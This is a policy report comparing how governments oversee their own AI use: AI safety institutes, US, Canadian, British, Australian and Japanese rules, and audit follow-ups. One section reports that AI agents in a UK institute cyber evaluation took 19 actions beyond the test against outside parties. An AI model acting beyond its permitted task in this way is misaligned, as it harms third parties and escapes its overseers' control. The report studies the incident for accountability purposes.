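OpenAI's security staff had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. They did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when they emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Its security team confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian institute did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

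The government responded with a rapid review. According to its *Terms of Reference*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the review in collaboration with the coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, the institute and Services Australia. The government later added the Office of AI, which was housed in the lead department. The review was to consider both the duties of AI companies and the government's own preparedness and response, so Services Australia was helping to review its own conduct.

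That office is responsible for more than safety. When Albanese created it in July 2026 to coordinate national AI standards, he also stressed that he wanted to attract investment from frontier AI companies. In Scimex's *Albanese announces Office of AI*, a collection of academics' reactions, Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University welcomed parts of the announcement but warned that the economic, social, security and environmental issues it brought together conflict.

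On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It did not publish the review's findings or the report itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The recommendations include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, exploring legal protections for developers who report incidents and near misses, and considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

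These may be good ideas, but without the findings nobody outside government can tell whether they fit what went wrong. The Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, said the review had found the country's cyber defences to be strong (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). Yet in late September the government had ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems (CNA, 2026, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*). These could be consistent, and the full report might show how.

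Much of what the public knows about the government's delays came out through Parliament. Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence, and on 23 November the minister for government services released almost 100 pages of it. These pages revealed the unnoticed email and the nine-day wait. They also showed that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. That worry is normal for people who work for ministers, and it is a good reason not to let them decide when findings are released.

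Services Australia had to take part in the review because it had the logs and knew the portal, and the institute's specialists were useful for similar reasons. But the review would have been more credible if someone with no stake in the outcome had led it and published the findings, leaving out technical details that could help an attacker. One possible leader was the new Cyber Incident Review Board, which, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, has six standing members and is tasked with reviewing significant incidents. Another was the national auditor, which had examined Services Australia's handling of cyber incidents in *Management of Cyber Security Incidents* (2024).

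A more independent body would still have left some doubt about publication. In October 2026, The Queenslander reported an accusation that the government had vetted a letter from an independent inquiry into AI, and that one senator feared interference (*'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted*).

### When the UK institute's own tests went wrong

In August 2026 the UK institute, itself a government body, disclosed that AI agents it was using in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against people and organisations outside the test.

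AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, staff gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempt failed because a person outside the institute was suspicious and rejected it.

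The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, when the security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm, and the agents had not broken out of the test environment or attacked the institute's own systems.

The institute openly acknowledged that its staff had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough as models improved. They also had no system designed to monitor the evaluation while it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to infer incorrectly that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task.

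The institute's own staff carried out the investigation. They scanned the records of all the runs automatically and had experts read them, then began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour. They planned an independent review by METR but had not yet agreed its scope with the group when they published the report. In September, the AI minister told Parliament that the summer's incidents had almost certainly been preventable. The minister belonged to the government whose institute had made the mistake.

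The institute did much better on publication than the Australian review. Within weeks, it released a detailed technical report that included facts embarrassing to the institute. But no law required this, and its staff also chose the outside reviewer. A future director with a more anxious minister could lawfully publish no report and appoint no outside reviewer. In the report, the institute describes itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", which may well be right, but it is not the best judge of its own practices.

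If the institute oversaw government AI, it would also have to apply its standards to itself. It runs some of the riskiest AI agents in government. A department told to restrict its agents' internet access could reasonably ask who had checked the institute's agents, so another body would need to inspect the institute's evaluations.

### Can an insider be independent enough?

Many respected overseers sit inside government. The United States has placed inspectors general in federal agencies since 1978. They investigate their own agency, have a legal right to its records, and report to both Congress and the agency's head. Internal auditors are even closer to the people they check. They usually report in private, which suits a manager who wants to know about a problem and can fix it. A department could use an institute's specialists this way now, without any change in the law.

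Insiders can also get access to more systems and information. A defence ministry will not show a secret targeting system to a university, and some tests for weapons risks require classified knowledge. An outside evaluator without security clearance could end up checking only harmless systems.

However, an overseer can have access to secrets without depending on a minister's goodwill. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how the intelligence agencies and police use surveillance. The Prime Minister appoints the commissioner for a three-year term, but normally needs the agreement of both Houses of Parliament to dismiss one early. Officials must by law hand over the documents the commissioner needs. The protection is incomplete because the Home Office funds the commissioner's work, and the Prime Minister can remove sensitive passages from the annual report before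 Parliament sees it. Even so, the commissioner has far stronger protections on appointment and access than any AI safety institute.

Such safeguards are weak if no one enforces them. American law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without that notice. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. The notice requirement still helped by making the breach obvious and giving the inspectors grounds to sue. The head of an AI safety institute who was dismissed in the same way would have much weaker grounds for a challenge.

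A government that wanted its institute to judge departments would therefore need a law that, at least, protects the institute's head, gives it a right of access, and sets a publication rule that ministers cannot waive, with narrow exceptions for security. The institute could remain part of the executive under such a law. But the law would not change a parent department's interest in wider AI adoption, so the government might also have to move the institute to a different parent.

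### What splitting the Atomic Energy Commission did

The United States has tried separating promotion from oversight before. A 1954 law made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. By the early 1970s, critics thought the commission was too lenient with an industry it wanted to succeed. At public hearings on emergency cooling systems, some of its own experts questioned the safety rules it was defending.

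Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, so the people who licensed reactors no longer worked for an organisation trying to get more built. The new regulator's five commissioners had fixed terms and needed the Senate's approval. No more than three could come from one party, and the law let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

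This fixed the most obvious conflict, but the new regulator inherited much of the old commission's regulatory staff and many of its habits. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential inquiry found that the regulator had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. In later decades, critics complained of the opposite, that a body with no stake in nuclear power had little reason to approve anything quickly. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to change its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. The law also lists the reasons for which a president may dismiss a commissioner, but President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without giving any of them.

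The most important limit for government AI is that Congress left most of the government's own nuclear weapons plants outside the new regulator's authority. The regulator licensed companies' power stations, but the Department of Energy both ran the weapons plants and judged their safety. Some of them, such as Hanford in Washington state and Rocky Flats in Colorado, became badly contaminated. Congress did not create an outside safety board for the plants until 1988. The board can investigate and publish recommendations, and the energy secretary has to answer publicly, but the board cannot order the department to comply.

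A country can therefore set up an independent regulator for an industry and still leave the government to check itself. Australia could do the same with the AI safety regulator it proposed after the Medicare incident, because all the duties ministers have described so far fall on AI companies.

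## Choosing between binding rules and advice inside government

None of the five AI safety institutes can order a department to change an AI system, but each of their governments has a central authority that tries to steer how departments use AI. Some of these authorities set rules with deadlines, some require agencies to publish what they do, and some give advice that agencies may decline. Most of the schemes have run long enough that we can compare what they required with what agencies did.

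### An American deadline with a duty to stop

The United States has the strictest scheme. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), replaced the Biden administration's rules in April 2025. OMB is the White House office that oversees how federal agencies spend money and manage themselves.

Its main requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that some uses qualify, such as biometric identification and decisions about federal jobs. An official who thinks one of these uses falls outside the definition has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

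For every high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system has to review;
- monitor the system for harmful effects;
- train the staff who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give people access to a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal;
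- take feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices. After that, an agency had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply.

Agencies have two official ways around the practices. A pilot is exempt if it is small, short and certified by the chief AI officer. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after concluding in writing that following the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

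The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. It creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a system that an agency should have stopped using cannot sue based on the memorandum alone. OMB can demand evidence from an agency, but it set no penalty for ignoring the rules.

### What agencies did at the deadline

The latest US federal inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them. GovExec puts the growth since 2024 at 105 per cent, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 per cent. The figures differ because they start from different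 totals for 2024.

Agencies classed 445 of these uses as high-impact. Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that more than 85 per cent of the deployed ones lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies had started publishing these inventories in January, so the figure probably describes the situation before the deadline better than after it.

The trade publication FedScoop then asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The responses, in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, varied widely:

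- Veterans Affairs completed the safeguards entries for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage.
- The Department of Labor said it had paused or stopped every use that did not meet the standards.
- The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy relabelled some uses as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements.
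- Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no updated inventory and did not respond.

Some agencies also overstated their compliance. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its update in July, more than three months late. It filled in most of the missing safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Under OMB's rule, DHS should have stopped using any deployed tool that lacked those safeguards in April. DHS did not explain what had happened to its tools in the meantime.

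Some of the department's other changes made its use of AI harder to follow. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate reader back to the pilot stage, although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted the entries about its safeguards. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, although OMB had told agencies to publish a justification for each such decision. It also deleted the entries it had already completed for the tool. By contrast, a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration gained the high-impact label.

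DHS also retired "Hurricane Score", which immigration officers had used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond while their cases were pending. DHS gave no public reason, so it is unclear whether OMB's rule caused the decision. Labor and Veterans Affairs provide better evidence that the rule changed what agencies did, because they stopped or withdrew AI uses while bringing their inventories into line with it.

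### When a new label replaces a safeguard

Whether an AI system counts as high-impact depends on its output being a "principal basis" for a decision, and agencies judge this for their own systems. The 2025 inventory includes 110 uses that OMB lists as presumed high-impact but that agencies decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

Of the AI uses that agencies flagged as risky in 2024 and that Brookings could match to 2025, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. But nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including some that helped FBI field offices sort threats. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 changes by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

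In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, encouraged agencies to apply this reasoning to recruitment. It advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence and reasoning behind the result before adopting it. Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* that the office wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a tool's summaries and recommendations can heavily influence a hiring decision even when a person makes it.

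The objection is a good one because the argument depends on how well the official does the review, which the minimum practices are partly meant to check. An agency could make the same argument about the British benefits model, even though it determines whose advance is delayed.

Relabelling may also explain why agencies have hardly used waivers. A waiver exempts an agency from one or more required practices and must be renewed every year, while successfully relabelling a tool as not high-impact removes all of them. FedScoop found one waiver in use, at the Department of Energy, for a tool the department had classed as not high-impact.

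DHS has since given itself a broader power through a directive that took effect in September 2026. Its chief AI officer can now waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its bans on certain uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). One of those bans covers improper large-scale surveillance. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions still apply to waivers of its minimum practices. But Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, says that the department's privacy and civil rights offices do not have to review waivers, and that waivers never expire. The National Archives, by contrast, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

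### Using contracts to steer suppliers

In a companion memorandum on buying AI, issued in April 2025, OMB told agencies to protect government data, avoid dependence on a single supplier and write contracts that help them meet the high-impact requirements. The General Services Administration has now finished the contract clause it was drafting when it signed its testing agreement with the US centre. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026).

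The final version drops most references to the administration's "unbiased AI principles". Suppliers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and must provide information about their testing methods on request. The government can still evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term critics find too vague.

A contract has an advantage over a memorandum because an agency can use ordinary legal remedies against a supplier that breaks it. A contract clause could therefore give testers information they would otherwise have to ask for as a favour, but it does not bind the agency that uses the supplier's product.

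### Canada's four impact levels

Canada has the oldest of these schemes. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and new systems had to comply from April 2020. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them.

Before using such a system, a department must fill in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels, from little or no impact at level I to very high impact at level IV. The department must then publish the assessment, tell people that it is using automation, explain the decision to them, and give them a way to challenge it. The requirements become stricter at higher levels. A system at level I or II may decide a case without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

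The scoring also rewards safeguards. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for reducing risk gets a 15 per cent deduction from its raw impact score. If a system has a raw score of 55 per cent, just above the 50 per cent boundary between levels II and III, the deduction moves it down to level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Rewarding safeguards makes sense, but the department answers the questions itself, so a few generous answers near a boundary can remove an important protection.

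Canada's Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure that the country's financial administration law allows, but a missing assessment does not automatically stop a system. By spring 2024, departments had published only about 20 assessments, while a university team led by Joanna Redden had counted 303 uses of AI in the federal government. The government's register listed more than 400 systems when it opened in November 2025.

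These figures do not give a compliance rate, because many of the listed systems are research tools, pilots or office assistants that the directive does not cover. But the gap is wide enough that someone should check each system that lacks an assessment. The directive had been in force for almost six years when the Government of Canada, in its 2025 strategy for the public service, gave a planned AI Centre of Expertise the job of developing ways to monitor and report on compliance.

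The published assessments are useful where they exist. For example, the immigration department rated its model for sorting visitor visa applications at level II, and only an officer can refuse an application. Outsiders can therefore see which mistakes the design is meant to prevent, and ask whether applicants the model does not approve wait much longer.

### Britain's slow start on transparency records

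Britain's main central rule is a duty to disclose. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which a public body describes what a tool does, what data it uses, how staff use its output and what risks it carries. It was voluntary when the government launched it in 2021. In February 2024 ministers announced it would become mandatory for central government departments, and they later extended the requirement to some other public bodies. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public.

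Departments were slow to respond. Nine months after the announcement, in late November 2024, the public collection had only nine records, and the press reported that no Whitehall department had added one in that time. The government published 14 more in December, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in January 2025, and the collection has grown since.

No statute requires a department to publish a record, and the standard sets no penalty for failing to do so. There is no complete public list of the tools the standard covers, so the number of missing records is unknown. Britain could learn from the American inventory, because a list of all uses, even a flawed one, shows which entries lack details.

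A good record can still give outsiders useful information, but they needed the separate fairness assessment to see how unevenly the benefits model referred different age groups.

The Government Digital Service runs the standard. Its *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, published in July 2025, sets out the terms of reference for a panel to bring in views from industry, academia and civil society. Such a panel can improve guidance, but it cannot replace someone who follows up on missing records.

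### Australia's policy and its review committee

Australia combines mandatory steps inside each agency with central advice. A revised policy from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) took effect on 15 December 2025. Agencies must keep an internal register of the AI uses the policy covers, name an accountable owner for each, and complete an impact assessment before deployment, according to DTA (2026). The first new requirement started on 15 June 2026 and the rest start in December 2026, so it is too early to judge most of them. The policy does not apply to the defence portfolio or the intelligence agencies.

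If a use is still rated high risk after the agency has planned its safeguards, it should go to the AI Review Committee, which the government set up in June 2026. DTA's *About the AI Review Committee* describes the committee's advice as "expert and non-binding". The committee can also look at an agency's response to a serious AI incident, but only after the agency has finished responding.

GovTech Review's *Federal government announces new AI Review Committee* (2026) reports that all six members of the committee are senior officials. The head of the DTA chairs it, and Kate Conroy, who runs the Australian institute, is a member. Conroy's membership gives the institute a more direct part in reviewing agencies' AI than its own mandate suggests. It also means she advises agencies whose AI her institute might later have to examine. The Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, is in a similar position,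 since she could receive a complaint about a system she has already advised on.

The committee has probably reviewed very few cases. *Appendix A*, the timetable in the Australian Government's AI plan, set a target of one or two initial reviews in late 2026. The committee is to be meeting every six weeks and reviewing all high-risk cases by early 2027. The DTA promised to publish communiqués after meetings, but its description of the committee does not give the number of completed reviews.

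New South Wales has a committee that is stronger in two respects. According to the NSW Government's *AI Review Committee*, agencies must refer any system rated high or critical risk, and the chair, the human rights lawyer Ed Santow, comes from a university. Agencies can still reject the committee's advice.

### One AI tool in the Australian process

In September 2026 the Department of Social Services disclosed a tool for the National Redress Scheme, which compensates people who experienced sexual abuse as children in institutions. The tool turns scanned and handwritten applications into searchable text. The department's main safeguard, recorded in APS AI Tracker, is that staff compare the text with the original before making any decision.

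Under the policy, the department would first enter the tool in its register and give it an accountable owner. An impact assessment would then consider fairness, safety, privacy, transparency, security and human-centred values. The assessor might worry that the tool would misread the name of an institution, or read the handwriting of older or disabled applicants less accurately. The check against the original should catch most of these errors if staff have time to do it properly.

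The next step depends on the tool's risk rating after the department accounts for this safeguard. If the rating is high, the committee reviews the tool and gives advice, and the department decides what to do. If it is medium or low, the tool need not go to the committee unless the department considers it highly sensitive, novel or complex. The public disclosure describes the safeguard but gives no risk rating, so a survivor reading it cannot tell whether the committee reviewed the tool.

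The department disclosed the tool about three months before most of the new requirements were due to start. It had promised in July to assess every proposed use for risk, legal, privacy and security issues, so it may well have assessed this one. Its register was still in development.

### What disclosure changed in Australia

Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. Fifty-five met the first deadline, according to Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test*. *AI transparency in Government leaderboard*, an analysis by the law firm Mallesons, reports that 60 per cent of the agencies bound by the requirement published on time. A year later, researchers still found many statements hard to locate or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). In Open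 Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency*, researchers called the duty "binding in theory but toothless in practice" because agencies face no penalty for ignoring it.

The statements have nevertheless changed a good deal. APS AI Tracker saves a copy of each one daily, according to Cybernetic Studio's *About this tracker*. Several agencies rewrote their statements in late February or early March 2026, shortly after the policy changed and about a year after the first deadline. DTA's *Standard for AI transparency statements* requires a review at least once a year, so the rules probably prompted many of the rewrites.

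Some rewrites revealed uses of AI that the public had not known about. The disability services regulator had said it did not use AI. APS AI Tracker's *NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission* shows that in February it disclosed an office assistant, a contact centre that analyses callers' sentiment, and a plan to have a language model annotate complaints. Other rewrites described new internal controls. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission* shows that the securities regulator reported a new assessment process and a register of uses with accountable owners, and promised to tell the DTA about high-risk uses.

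Agencies also removed commitments from their statements. The veterans' department disclosed that it was analysing the text of claims but dropped its promises to monitor its use of AI and to review the statement annually, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*. The DTA's standard still requires the annual review. The Commonwealth Grants Commission replaced a commitment about how AI would affect the public with a description of what it "does not currently use", according to APS AI Tracker's *Commonwealth Grants Commission*.

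These edits are weak evidence of how agencies use AI in practice. The disability regulator may have just started using AI, or it may have already been using it and denied this in its statement. The veterans' department may still monitor its tools as carefully as before. When an agency adds a promise that staff will check every output, readers still don't know how long staff spend on each check or how often they disagree with the system. A few weeks of case records would answer these questions better than more statements would.

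Agencies can also adopt the same wording without changing what they do. Cybernetic Studio's *APS AI Transparency Tracker* shows single passages from the official template appearing in dozens of transparency statements. A copied sentence about human oversight does not show that the agency practises it.

### How Japan divides the work

Japan's Digital Agency writes the rules for generative AI, and each ministry's chief AI officer applies them. The officer judges the risk of a proposed use by who will use the system, what the work involves, whether the system will learn from confidential or personal information, and whether an official will review the output before anyone relies on it. The Digital Agency's advisory board then advises on the uses most likely to be high-risk.

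This arrangement gives ministries a named person to consult and a specialist board for difficult cases, without a central office having to approve every chatbot. But the officer who should report a risky project may also be responsible for getting the ministry to use more AI. There is also little public evidence of whether any ministry has dropped a project because of the board's advice.

### Which rules changed what agencies did

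The table compares the main duties under the five schemes.

| Scheme | Main duty | Deadline | Consequence of a breach | What agencies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum | Seven practices for high-impact AI | 3 April 2026 | Agency must stop the use; no separate penalty | Some stopped or withdrew uses, some relabelled them, and DHS was over three months late |
| Canadian directive | Publish an impact assessment and follow the rules for its level | April 2020 for new systems | Treasury Board may act; no automatic stop | About 20 assessments by spring 2024; over 400 systems on the register in late 2025, many outside the directive |
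| British standard | Publish a record for each tool it covers | Mandatory for departments from 2024 | No statutory penalty | 9 records in November 2024, 33 in January 2025 |
| Australian policy | Register and assess uses; publish a statement | Statements by February 2025; new duties from June and December 2026 | No penalty for a missing statement | About 60 per cent published statements on time; too early to judge most new duties |
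| Japanese rules | Chief AI officer judges risk; board advises on risky uses | May 2025 | No fixed penalty | Little public evidence |

Only the American rule has clear evidence that agencies withdrew AI systems to comply with it. A likely reason is that it set out in advance what would happen to a system without safeguards. An official at Veterans Affairs who could not complete the entries by April had to stop the tool, move it back or find an exemption, whereas a British official who did not publish a record could carry on as before.

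However, the rule worked only where agencies were willing to apply it to themselves. OMB could ask for an agency's reasons for a downgrade but did not have to approve it, and DHS missed the deadline without any visible consequence. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, and its inspector general has since told it to classify its AI uses better (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). For such a rule to work, someone outside the agency should check at least a sample of the uses it has classified as low-risk. Canada and Australia need the same check, because their agencies also supply the answers that determine how strict the rules will be.

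An AI safety institute could give agencies useful technical help with testing. When an agency cannot inspect a model, OMB lets it test the model by asking questions and observing the answers, or by sending test data to the supplier. An agency with little expertise could satisfy that requirement with a very weak test. The US centre could tell the agency which tests are worth doing, and the agency's reviewer could then ask why it had skipped any of them.

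Stricter rules have drawbacks. An agency that fears a long assessment may avoid a helpful tool, or call it something else to escape it, so the Office of Personnel Management had some reason to worry about excessive caution. Applying all seven American practices to a program that formats job advertisements would be wasteful. The heavier duties should apply to systems that can delay a payment, refuse a service or lead to someone's detention, whether or not an official signs the final decision.

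Advice can also change what agencies do if ignoring it has consequences. The Australian committee's advice would carry more weight if an agency that rejected it had to publish its reasons, with exceptions for security. The agency would still make the decision, but a minister would have to defend it if the system later failed in the way the committee had predicted.

Disclosure works best when outsiders can compare versions. Journalists had to compare the July inventory with the one from January to notice that DHS had deleted its safeguards entries. In Australia, a university project keeps the old statements. The central authorities could keep old versions themselves at little cost, and could require an agency to explain any downgrade or deleted safeguard when it makes the change.

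## Using auditors, privacy regulators and courts outside the executive

The central authorities that write the rules for government AI answer to the same governments as the agencies that must follow those rules. National audit offices, privacy regulators and courts are more independent of ministers, and they have legal powers that no AI safety institute has. An auditor can demand an agency's records and publish its findings. Some privacy regulators can order an agency to change how it handles data, and a court can declare a whole scheme unlawful.

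Auditors are also hard to remove. The head of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) serves for 15 years and the heads of the British and Australian audit offices for 10, and the executive cannot dismiss any of them on its own. But even when an independent body correctly identifies a problem with a system, the agency can take years to change it.

### American auditors and their open recommendations

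In December 2023 GAO reported on how 23 civilian agencies kept track of their AI. Twenty had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five had given complete information about every use. Two had listed tools that turned out not to be AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, mostly to correct their lists or finish plans that the law or the president already required.

Ten of the 19 agencies agreed with all of GAO's recommendations to them. Three agreed in part, four took no position, and two disagreed with one recommendation each. GAO found in a follow-up that, by July 2025, agencies had carried out four of the 35 recommendations, and 16 agencies had carried out none.

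The count is a rough guide to what changed. GAO closed one of the four because an executive order from President Biden had already met it, but President Trump has since revoked that order. Some open recommendations were partly done. OMB, for example, had issued most of the guidance GAO wanted but not a template for agencies' plans. GAO also asks for proof, so it left a recommendation open when the Environmental Protection Agency reported that it had a new governance plan but did not supply the documents.

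GAO has little leverage over the White House offices that write the rules. Officials at OMB and the White House science office declined to meet its auditors for the 2025 follow-up, although the science office sent written comments. In March 2026 GAO compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges that an expert panel had identified in agencies' use of AI. The guidance fully addressed two of them. OMB did not comment on the draft report, and GAO lists both its recommendations as open.

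Agencies agree more readily to modest requests. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommended that four agencies collect and share what they learn from buying AI, and all four agreed, according to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). The Small Business Administration also accepted GAO's advice to set up procedures for publishing its AI inventory. A senator had asked in 2024 why the agency left out fraud-detection tools that its officials had discussed in public. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency's AI policies were still under revision in April 2026.

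### How far GAO got inside the Pentagon

GAO also audits the defence department, which OMB's rules cover only in part and which is hard for any outside body to examine. In October 2026 GAO reported on the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme, its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, including Maven, which detects objects in images and video so that military commands can locate them.

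The Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The council that coordinates the programme did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said they had run into problems in those months that the council could have helped with. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, adds that the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its own plan.

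The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. But earlier recommendations on similar problems were still open in May, and GAO was sceptical enough to ask Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry them out.

This audit is good evidence of how the department manages military AI but weak evidence of how the systems behave. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, each of which described one use, and did not claim that the ten were typical. The Air Force complained that suppliers' models were opaque, and the Marine Corps said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks. If the services cannot examine these systems properly, an auditor who relies on their answers will not learn much about the systems' behavior.

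### Britain's auditors work through Parliament

The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) surveyed government bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) and found that 37 per cent of respondents had deployed AI, with 74 uses between them. The NAO cannot order departments to act, but the Commons Public Accounts Committee uses its reports to question the officials who run departments. The head of the NAO attended the committee's hearing on this report in January 2025, according to the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2025). Two months later, the committee published its own recommendations in *Use of AI in government* (2025).

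In May 2026 the technology department updated the committee on six of those recommendations. It had completed one, on digital skills, and postponed the other five, which concerned the cost of outdated computer systems, the buying of AI, and digital leadership. Most of the five were moved from early 2026 to the autumn or later, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The department blamed the delays on slow recruitment and the reorganisation of government, and said it still intended to carry out all five. Two months later the Prime Minister abolished the department, so the committee will have to hold its successors to that promise.

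The committee has had more effect when it asked for something specific. Its criticism led to the published fairness assessment of the benefit-advances model.

The NAO acknowledges that it can audit little AI so far. In its AI strategy, the NAO (2026) plans a small number of case studies in 2026–27, consistent methods for priority audits between 2027 and 2029, and routine auditing of AI across government only between 2030 and 2035. In the meantime, it relies partly on departments' own audit committees, for which it wrote the *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026). The timetable is realistic for a body that has to train its own staff, but many of today's systems will be out of use before the NAO can audit them routinely.

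### The Australian tax office's 43 models

In February 2025, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) published an audit of how the Australian Taxation Office governs its AI. By May 2024, the tax office was using 43 models it had built, some of which help it identify tax returns that may be wrong.

The tax office's data ethics framework required an assessment of each model, but 74 per cent of the models in use did not have a completed one. The auditors also found no evidence that anyone was regularly monitoring the performance of the 14 models the office had deployed since July 2023. For the models that review work-related expenses, staff had considered two possible sources of bias but could not show that they had checked whether the data suited the purpose. The ANAO rated the tax office's arrangements "partly effective".

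The tax office agreed to all seven recommendations. It had started to change before the audit came out, setting up a governance committee for data and analytics in September 2024. It was due to have an AI policy by December 2025, but in late February 2026 it was still promising to release a standalone policy "soon". By April its chief data officer was describing a policy that allows only approved tools for approved uses and makes human oversight mandatory (Watson 2026, *Speech to Australian Government Data Summit*). The tax office had also planned to monitor all its models by December 2026. It has not published a list of the recommendations it has completed.

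The ANAO found these gaps by reading records and did not test whether the models were accurate. The Auditor-General, Caralee McLiesh, wrote that her office would concentrate on governance while it built the capability for more technical audits. Audits of governance alone could still find many gaps. Of 56 public bodies that told the ANAO they used AI, 36 had policies on governing it and 15 had policies on assurance, according to Mallesons' *AI governance in government*.

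| Audit | Recommendations | Accepted | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies' AI inventories and plans, December 2023 | 35, to 19 agencies | In full by 10 agencies | 4 by July 2025 |
| US guidance on AI and privacy, March 2026 | 2 | No reply from OMB | None confirmed |
| US agencies' purchases of AI, April 2026 | 4 | All | No public tally |
| Pentagon's Responsible AI programme, October 2026 | 2 | Both | Too early |
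| UK use of AI in government, March 2025 | 6 covered by the May 2026 update | The department promised all 6 | 1, with 5 postponed |
| Australian tax office, February 2025 | 7 | All | No public tally |

Agencies accept far more audit recommendations than they carry out, partly because agreeing to a recommendation is easy. The share completed after two years is therefore a useful measure of how well an audit arrangement works.

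### A Canadian ruling on face searches

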